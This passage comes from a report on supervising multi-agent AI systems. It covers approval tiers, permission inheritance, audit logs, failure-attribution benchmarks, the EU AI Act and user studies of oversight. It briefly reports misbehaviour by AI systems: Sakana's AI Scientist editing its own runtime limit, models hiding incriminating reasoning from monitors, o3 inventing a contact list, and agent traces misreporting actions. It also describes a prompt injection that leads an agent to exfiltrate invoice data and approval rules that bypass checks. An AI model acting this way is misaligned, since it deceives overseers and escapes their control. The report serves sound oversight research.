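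Supervisors have less graduated control at higher levels of autonomy, and reviews of supervision complain about the situation at level 5. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level and that a capable agent need not be highly autonomous. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but little agency. Limiting the cleaning agent to read-only access to the old database would have reduced its agency without adding any approvals.

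An agent's level can also understate its risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained a new tool, such as one that can alter a database.

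One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on test tasks without human help, then add help until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to do its job, not how much supervision it needs to avoid harm. An agent that completed every migration without help but deleted a few hundred customer records could still be rated level 5 if the test checked only whether the migrated records arrived.

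### Where tiers fail

Tiers depend on someone being able to tell in advance which actions matter. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could do this reliably, and a person who writes the rules has the same problem.

Actions that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful result. For example, an agent that can safely delete one duplicate record may do harm by deleting 1,900. HiveMQ partly addresses this by advising customers to choose a lane according to the widest effect an action could have, since changing a threshold on one sensor carries the same risk rating as changing it across a whole site. A limit on the total, such as 50 deletions per run without approval, would also help. Neither measure deals with different actions that are harmful only in combination. Suppose an agent copies customer addresses into a file, saves the file in a project folder and later makes the folder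 public so that a contractor can read the plans. A rule that checks each action separately could reasonably allow all three, which would put the addresses online.

HiveMQ also moves an action to a stricter lane if the agent's confidence falls below a threshold that the customer sets. This does not catch mistakes the agent is confident about. For example, a subagent may be very sure that two records with the same name and address are duplicates when they are not.

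Permissions can also spread further than the supervisor intended. Anthropic warns that all subagents in Claude Code inherit the parent agent's permission mode if that mode skips permission checks, accepts file edits automatically, or leaves approvals to an automated classifier. A supervisor who turns on automatic edits because she trusts the parent agent with a small job also turns them on for every subagent it creates.

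Approvals given at one point can disable checks at another. Developers who build on Anthropic's tools can add their own function to decide whether an agent may use a tool, but Anthropic warns that this function is skipped when an earlier rule or mode has approved the tool call. A company could write a check on deletions, then months later add a broad approval rule that reduces prompts but silently bypasses the check.

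Finally, people can misjudge whether an action is reversible. HiveMQ asks whether anyone can restore the previous state, how long that would take, and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result first. By this test, an email to a customer is irreversible. The answers can depend on circumstances. HiveMQ lists changes to alert routing as reversible, but if a machine overheats while its alerts are going to the wrong person, restoring the routing won't undo the damage. Similarly, Anthropic explains that Claude Code's mode for accepting edits automatically also approves common file commands within the working directory, including those that move and copy files. On most systems, these commands can overwrite an existing file of the same name, and recovering it depends on having a copy elsewhere.

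### Stopping and undoing

When an action gets past the tiers, the supervisor has to stop the agent or undo what it did. *Regulating AI Agents* explains why both can fail. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

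A supervisor can use a stop button without a list of triggers, but she needs to know what state the system will be in afterward. If she stops a database migration halfway, some customers may exist in both databases and others in only one, and staff may already have updated records in the new one. Restoring the old database from a backup would then erase those updates. It would be safer for the agent to work in batches and check each one before starting the next, so that she could return the system to its state after any completed batch.

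Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let overseers bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the assumption that halting an agent or reversing its actions is always technically feasible. It also finds that providers must design and explain such measures, but that the companies using the system have no clear duty to put them into practice. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents may not count as high-risk.

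### What thirty products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the broadest audit of product documentation. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, then selected 30 agents. Each had to work with limited human involvement, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general work, which ruled out tools that only write code. Each also had to show signs of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 agents are 12 chat products such as Claude Code, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

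Seven of the paper's authors recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources. They looked for the agent's level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, which actions need approval, whether an approval covers later actions, whether the user can revoke it, and how the user can stop the agent. They also recorded how users can monitor what the agent does and whether users can track its use. Another eight pieces of information covered safety, including containment, internal evaluations, outside testing and known incidents.

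Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, can run autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. On some business platforms, a supervisor can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which is close to the all-or-nothing control that reviews describe. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun.

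Approval rules varied with the type of product. Three command-line tools asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as payments. Five agents let users watch critical actions live. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, unlike HiveMQ's, but HubSpot agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. Ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve gave users no usage statistics, or only notified them when they reached a limit.

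These figures give mixed support to the claim that supervisors have too few options between letting an agent run and stopping it. The most widely known products have several partial controls. The gap looks widest on business platforms, where an incoming email may start an agent while nobody is watching. The platform's maker often leaves the guardrails to the customer, so a customer who never sets up tiers of control may have none.

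Developers disclose less about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of entries across the whole Index. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented testing by outsiders. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the product's tools, permissions and approval rules.

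### Undocumented does not mean absent

Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they confirmed that a feature doesn't exist and "None found" when they found no public information about it. The distinction matters because they ran no experiments on the products. They created accounts and tried demonstrations where possible, but they could easily have missed a control that appears only in a paying company's administration screen. They also searched only in English and Mandarin.

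Two of the four agents without a documented stop, Alibaba's and n8n's, have open-source frameworks. For such products, the researchers read the documentation but not the code, so a stop function could exist in the code and still be missing from the Index. Developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The count of 20 agents with a documented stop is therefore best read as a minimum for how many offer one. The number that stop reliably could be lower, because the researchers did not test the stop functions.

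The Index places Claude Code anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on whether the user has it plan without acting or lets it approve its own steps. Two people using the same product may therefore supervise it quite differently.

The AI Agent Index describes products as of 31 December 2025, and its website still presented that edition as the newest in June 2026. An earlier edition covered 67 agents, but the selection criteria and most of the fields have since changed, so comparing the two editions would reveal little about whether controls have improved.

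Later works that cite the Index don't add independent evidence about these products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the agent ecosystem "generally lacks transparency and standardized safety practices", but cites the Index in the same passage. Some of the sources also share authors. Kevin Feng worked on both the Index and the autonomy scale it uses, and Noam Kolt worked on both the Index and *Regulating AI Agents*.

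## What supervisors can see during a run and reconstruct afterwards

Some agent products show detailed traces, but these help a supervisor only if they contain the facts she needs and she can find them. Researchers have studied both conditions mostly on finished runs, so their findings apply more to auditing a run afterwards than to seeing what an agent does during it.

### What an audit record needs

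Suppose a customer complains a week after the database migration, and a colleague of the supervisor has to find out what happened to the missing record. Agents have one advantage over human staff here. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail. The colleague would need roughly these entries about the deletion:

| Part of the record | Entry for the deletion | Problem if it is missing |
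|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The cleaning subagent in this particular run | The database log lists every deletion under the supervisor's name |
| Delegation | The orchestrator's instruction to the subagent, word for word, and the supervisor's instruction behind it | Nobody can tell who introduced the idea of deleting |
| Permission | Write access to the old database, on auto-approve | Nobody can tell whether a person approved this action |
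| Tool call and arguments | The delete command, including the matching rule | The colleague can't work out why the agent chose these records |
| Result | 1,900 records deleted, with their contents | Nobody knows which customers to restore |
| Order of events | After the duplicate search, before the copying | The colleague may blame the copying subagent |

Each running agent needs its own identity, because a system may run several copies of the same agent at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, therefore recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances. It also explains how an organisation can know which agent was at fault but not who was responsible for it. The agent may have used a shared account, it may serve several people without recording whose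 task it is doing, or nobody may have linked its identity to an owner. Reid and colleagues think existing identity standards can close these gaps within a single organisation.

Delegation and permission need separate log entries because an agent may have permission to delete records that nobody asked it to delete. The log also needs the exact wording of each instruction, because an orchestrator rewrites instructions before passing them on.

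Timestamps may not show the order of events when subagents run in parallel on machines whose clocks differ slightly. It is safer to record in each log entry which message or result prompted the event.

The log also has to be stored where the agents can't change it. Sakana's AI Scientist tried to edit the code that limited its running time, and an agent with write access to its own log could edit the log too, or delete it while tidying a folder. To prevent this, the harness can write the log to a separate account that accepts new entries but no changes. Engineers can also add a short code to each entry, calculated from the previous entry, so that a check can detect later alterations.

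Records that researchers use to diagnose failures can contain much less detail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause of failed runs, records each step's input, output and acting agent, along with identifiers for the step and the agent. These fields may be enough to find a faulty step, but they don't show who authorised it.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

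Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own actions a poor and possibly harmful substitute for a proper record, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A model that explains a past action generates new text to fit the information in front of it. If the cleaning subagent's context no longer exists when an investigator asks why it deleted the records, the model that answers has to work from the same log as the investigator. It could answer "I matched names and addresses" even if the subagent had matched on surnames alone.

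Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence. Reid and colleagues describe it as a scratch-pad where the model works through its response, and note that a model can't solve some tasks without writing certain things there. Even so, the written reasoning may not match the strategy the model acts on. Training a model to score well with a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make that reasoning less reliable, because the model may learn to leave out incriminating parts. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training.

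A stated reason can still be a useful lead. If the subagent reports that it matched names and addresses, the colleague can check this against the arguments of the delete command and the records it deleted.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the current discussion of agent records goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents*, a January 2024 proposal by Chan, Ezell and colleagues. They assessed three measures: identifiers that show which agent is in an interaction, real-time monitoring while agents run, and activity logs for later investigation. They use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. This is broader than a supervisor's view of one run, and they expect its users to include regulators.

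An agent's identifier could be a line in the header of its request to a website, or a watermark in an image it produces. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the underlying system, that particular agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier in its transactions to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

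Chan and colleagues expect software to do most real-time monitoring, because agents act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. The software has to respond immediately, so it is suited to enforcing clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use. It could also catch problems that are invisible in any one agent, such as many agents moving money at the same moment. If an agent is about to do something unusually consequential, the software could pause the agent until the user approves, as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

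A monitor that relies on error messages would miss many failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. The migration is an example, since every command in it succeeded.

Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company running the agent and the providers of its tools keep activity logs. In the migration, the agent's log would contain the delete command and the database's log would contain its effect. If the two logs didn't match, an investigator would know that at least one was wrong or incomplete.

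Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption of these measures, partly because of privacy. When an agent handles someone's travel, messages and files, a log of its activity also records much of that person's life. Some cloud providers already offered business customers language models with no stored logs, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse. A supervisor at one of those businesses would have to keep her own records, because the provider would have no logs to give her after an accident. Most of these measures would not cover users who run agents on their own hardware.

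Adoption since 2024 seems to have been uneven, with logging probably the furthest along. Agent frameworks were already recording some actions in 2024, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires logging the whole chain of actions, according to Reid and colleagues. Some products also monitor in real time, as Claude Code does when an automated classifier decides whether to approve actions. Identifiers that work between companies are further behind. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still list agent identity standards among the gaps, and explain that each organisation's logs and identities stay within that organisation unless the parties build something shared.

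Subagents are particularly hard to track. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody had a method in 2024 for determining when an agent had created one. A product's own harness can record this, but an outside service that receives a subagent's request may have no way to tell that a subagent sent it.

### A complete record can be unreadable

The Magentic-One run that Passi and Singh describe comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). The system has an orchestrator and separate agents for writing code, running it, reading files and browsing the web. It gave a wrong answer about the presidents' birthplaces after 90 messages and 7,230 words of log (the correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu). It also gave a wrong answer to a question about a baseball player's 1977 season, after 71 messages and 6,368 words.

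Epperson and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers, who saved all of a run's messages to one text file and read it afterwards. The file contained the messages, but the developers had to find the error themselves. Some messages were hard to interpret even individually, such as the output of scripts that the agents had written.

Passi and Singh add that users often can't work out from the available records why an agent relaxed a constraint, or why the system treated one agent's answer as authoritative. The relevant information may also be scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and context. A short summary would be easier to read but could easily omit the detail that matters, as the orchestrator's report on the migration did. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Clicking on "38,100 records" in the migration report could lead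 the supervisor to the count, and from there to the 1,900 deletions.

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, a tool that gives an overview of the run and saves the agents' state before each message. A developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The developer can then test a theory about the cause of a failure, which isn't possible by reading alone. The method suits trivia questions better than the migration, because rerunning the migration safely would require a copy of the old database.

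### Finding the agent and the step that failed

If people struggle with these logs, a language model might read them instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* on Who&When, a dataset they built from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that 126 of these were runs by teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled for particular questions, and 58 were hand-crafted runs from Magentic-One.

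For each failure, a model had to name the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting that one action, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have made the run succeed. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest one counts.

Human experts found this hard. Three of them spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

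Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of locating an error in a log, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2 per cent.

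Results have improved considerably since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reports the highest step accuracy so far on the algorithm-assembled teams, by its own comparison, and a tie for the highest on the Magentic-One runs. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, when the diagnosing model did not have the correct answer to the original question.

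| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving the log, GPT-4o (2025) | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Step by step, Opus 5 (2026) | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
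| Influence graphs, Opus 5 (2026) | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

In 2025, all three methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step in the assembled teams' runs. Most of the improvement since then seems to come from better models. The step-by-step method's score rose from 15.3 to 42.4 per cent with the newer model, and influence graphs added another 13 points. The comparison is rough, because the prompts may differ and newer models may have seen this public dataset in training.

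Even the best method on Magentic-One finds the right step in only 17 of 58 runs. A rival method, CHIEF, is better at identifying the agent at fault there, with 72.4 per cent accuracy, but it still names the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time.

Longer runs are harder to analyse, and the accuracy of all three 2025 methods fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. One wave of subagents in Ding and colleagues' set-up could produce 12,800 steps. Zhang and colleagues also assume that exactly one agent acts at a time, so their results may not carry over to subagents working in parallel.

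### What the accuracy scores leave out

A supervisor might be satisfied with a tool that gets close to the right step. In *DeFA* (2026), a step-by-step baseline found the exact step in 27.2 per cent of Who&When runs and came within three steps of it in 60.9 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the assembled teams' runs have at most ten steps, so a window of seven can cover most of a run. Zhang and colleagues left these runs out of their own test for that reason. On the Magentic-One runs alone, their best method came within three steps 30.2 per cent of the time.

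A program can also score well on these tests without using the content of the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor. If errors tend to occur early, for example, a program that always guesses an early step will score well. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

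It also cites studies that question whether a failure has a single responsible step. Suppose that at step three of the migration, the orchestrator asked for duplicates to be removed without defining them, and the cleaning subagent deleted the records at step nine. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error could well be the orchestrator's vague request, because a better one would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead looks for the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. Without a backup, that point is the deletion, and the cleaning subagent is responsible. Both answers are reasonable. Neither method can be used to attribute the failure to an ambiguous instruction from the supervisor or to an account with too many permissions, because the only candidates are agents.

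The number of agents seems to be part of what makes attribution difficult. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests its system on 1,750 multi-agent runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, and leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". But it also keeps only runs that contain a single error, which avoids the hardest disputes.

Other researchers classify failures instead of locating them. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The migration had a failure from each group, since the instruction was vague, the copying subagent never received the original count, and nobody compared the final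 number with 40,000.

A company could use such categories to decide what to look for, but a small sample would miss rare problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs. A sample of 50 contained every broad category of failure, but only 81 per cent of the 26 detailed ones. Among the rarest were agents failing to share information and misreading tool output. Researchers often use language models to classify failures, and *MAESTRO* found that different models can disagree about the cause of the same failure.

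Automated diagnosis works better across many runs than on a single run. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures. A company could use such results to decide which agent to repair first, even if it couldn't reliably explain to a customer what happened to her record.

### Making runs easier to reconstruct

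Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigation may fail to identify the agent that caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete or fragmented. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to find, as in Who&When. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems. For the third, Reid and colleagues would attribute the outcome to the participating agents together. They also want organisations to decide in advance which people are accountable, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one culprit.

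One of several proposals for making runs easier to follow is to replace free text between agents with a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields, and to give human overseers a readable version that states the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. For example, suppose an employee asks for a flight to Sydney. If the request is passed on as free text, the receiving agent assumes the wrong departure airport and books the flight. With a form, it finds the airport field empty and asks for the missing information.

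In the migration, a form with a field for "definition of duplicate" would have exposed the problem before the deletion, and software could have paused the run until the field was filled in. But someone would have had to think of including that field.

Another proposal is a graph that shows overseers how information flows between agents, which might also help automated tools. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that existing methods for diagnosing failures rely mainly on traces and don't explicitly include the structure of communication between agents.

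A graph of messages alone can fail to show how an error spread. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have shown that the file had no source.

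Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the review process itself. An organisation would periodically select finished runs and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. It would measure how accurate they were, how long they took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they felt. For the migration, this could mean giving a colleague the full record and half an hour to find the matching rule. The test measures auditability directly, whereas an inventory of logs shows only that records exist. It also uses the organisation's own runs and staff, which controlled experiments on reading traces usually can't do.

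Reid and colleagues offer these measures as options for organisations to weigh, but don't assess how well they work. The need for them varies. In conversations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately, except in coding. When businesses do chain agents in stages, often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the whole original context. Such runs should be easier to reconstruct than those in Who&When.

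### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping and oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor their operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

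Besides the stop function, Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The high-risk category has two main parts. One covers sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, with some exceptions for narrow tasks. The other covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products now start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review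 reported both new dates in July 2026.

An agent that moves customer records between databases would normally fall outside both parts, so these articles wouldn't require a log or an overseer for it. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but Article 12 sets a purpose for the log without listing agent identities, delegated instructions or tool arguments. A company might therefore meet the requirement with a log that doesn't show which subagent rejected an applicant.

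Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them, decides whom to hire and then analyses the new employees' performance. Bias in such an agent could take years to show, and by then the early logs might no longer exist. But keeping them longer creates another problem, because they would contain applicants' personal data, which EU data-protection law restricts.

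## Experiments on whether people catch agents' mistakes

A company can keep complete logs without knowing whether its staff would notice a mistake in them. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which results are wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe three connected studies of how people check an agent's trace. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, who worked for a large technology firm and had some familiarity with AI agents.

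### Running three tasks at once

Magentic-UI already has many of the features that reviews of supervision recommend. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needs their approval for irreversible actions. The screen shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and saved screenshots.

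In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online cart, save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to an alphabetical list, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

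In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the cart contained only two items, but according to the trace the agent had added three, and the participant read this and believed it. A clearer display of the trace wouldn't have helped, because the trace was wrong.

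This study also offers some evidence on supervising several runs at once. Eight participants wanted to leave the agent working and come back later, but nine complained that its reports were long, repetitive or poorly organised. One said it was hard to resume following a run after missing the moment when something happened. Nobody ran the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show whether multitasking caused any of the errors. The three tasks were also independent of each other, unlike the work in the database migration, where one subagent's mistake became the next subagent's input.

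### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A "citation" display described the answer and the process in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. It included little about the process.

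Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge runs that had already finished. They could also open the full trace. With each display, they made 23 judgements of wrong answers. They were correct in 9 (39 per cent) with the flowchart, 12 (52 per cent) with the citation display and 15 (65 per cent) with the specification. Each display came with its own three tasks, which may explain part of the six-judgement gap between the best and worst displays. The specification took longest, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, although these times include thinking aloud. On average, participants liked Magentic-UI's full trace less than the three displays but thought it best for checking an answer.

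### Faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption highlighted the text and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

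| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) when people missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

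Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results vary. When participants caught a wrong answer, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference was roughly 0.67 standard deviations. A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65, and g is negative because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

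The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, and effects anywhere in that range are reasonably compatible with the data. The new interface may therefore improve accuracy, but any improvement was too small or too variable to detect with 12 people. A simple comparison of the same 12 people under two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

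The increase in confidence is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and only barely. The estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Some participants probably missed more than one error, but the formula treats all the errors as independent, so the true uncertainty is likely greater.

The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary display. In this small sample, the new interface reduced false alarms but not missed errors.

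### Why a sensible process can mislead

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a full trace contains the error but overwhelms the reader, while a summary of the process is easy to read but can make a wrong answer look right. In the second study, six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One found it logical that the agent had visited a website and then its directory of people.

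A flowchart of the database migration could mislead in the same way, because the sequence of steps was sensible and the mistake was in the rule for identifying duplicates.

The main evidence for this explanation is what participants said about their own decisions, and they may have mentioned the process only because it was on the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may also have caused the false confidence in the third study. The researchers added these ticks by hand but followed the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

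### Letting people edit plans and actions

People might judge an agent's plan more critically if they could change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. One group let the agent plan and act alone, one could edit its plan, one checked each action, and one did both. People who checked actions could accept an action, give feedback or specify a different one.

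Editing the plan didn't help people judge it. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as "calibrated" when a participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a flawed one. Average calibration was about 50 per cent in all four groups. On the three tasks with flawed plans, it was between 3 and 27 per cent, so most people trusted plans the researchers had rated as flawed.

This measure is somewhat harsh. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78 per cent of the time when it planned and acted alone. Participants who trusted that plan to work were therefore usually right, although the measure counted them as wrong. He and colleagues also compared people's trust in the execution with its actual result. By that measure, calibration was about 65 per cent in every group, so involvement made no difference either.

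Control improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In a currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, and the agent left one out. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10 to 13 per cent succeeded with editing. In an alarm task, the plan was already correct, and success fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people could edit it and the agent then acted alone. Checking actions raised success on a travel task from 6 to 23 per cent, because people could reject an unsuitable itinerary. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54 per cent with no involvement and 56 per cent when people were involved in both editing the plan and checking actions. People who did both reported a heavier mental load.

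Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they had trouble telling which plans needed changing. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, though, and participants were working on somebody else's tasks for small bonuses. People who know what they want from their own trip or bank account may judge a plan better.

### Automation bias or ordinary difficulty?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, an agent wrote short Python functions for participants, and the researchers planted defects that still passed the checks shown on screen. They warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

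This is consistent with automation bias, but the experiment can't show that automation bias was the cause. No group reviewed the same code believing a person had written it, and subtle defects in someone else's code are hard to find whoever wrote it. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

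Attention probably mattered too. In some tasks, the checks failed visibly and a comment explained the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful only briefly, though the 1 of 11 comes from just six people.

Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35, though practice could also explain this improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed.

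### What a permission prompt leaves out

The best evidence in favour of visibility comes from an experiment on permission prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both allowed, so the prompt looks fine.

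Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
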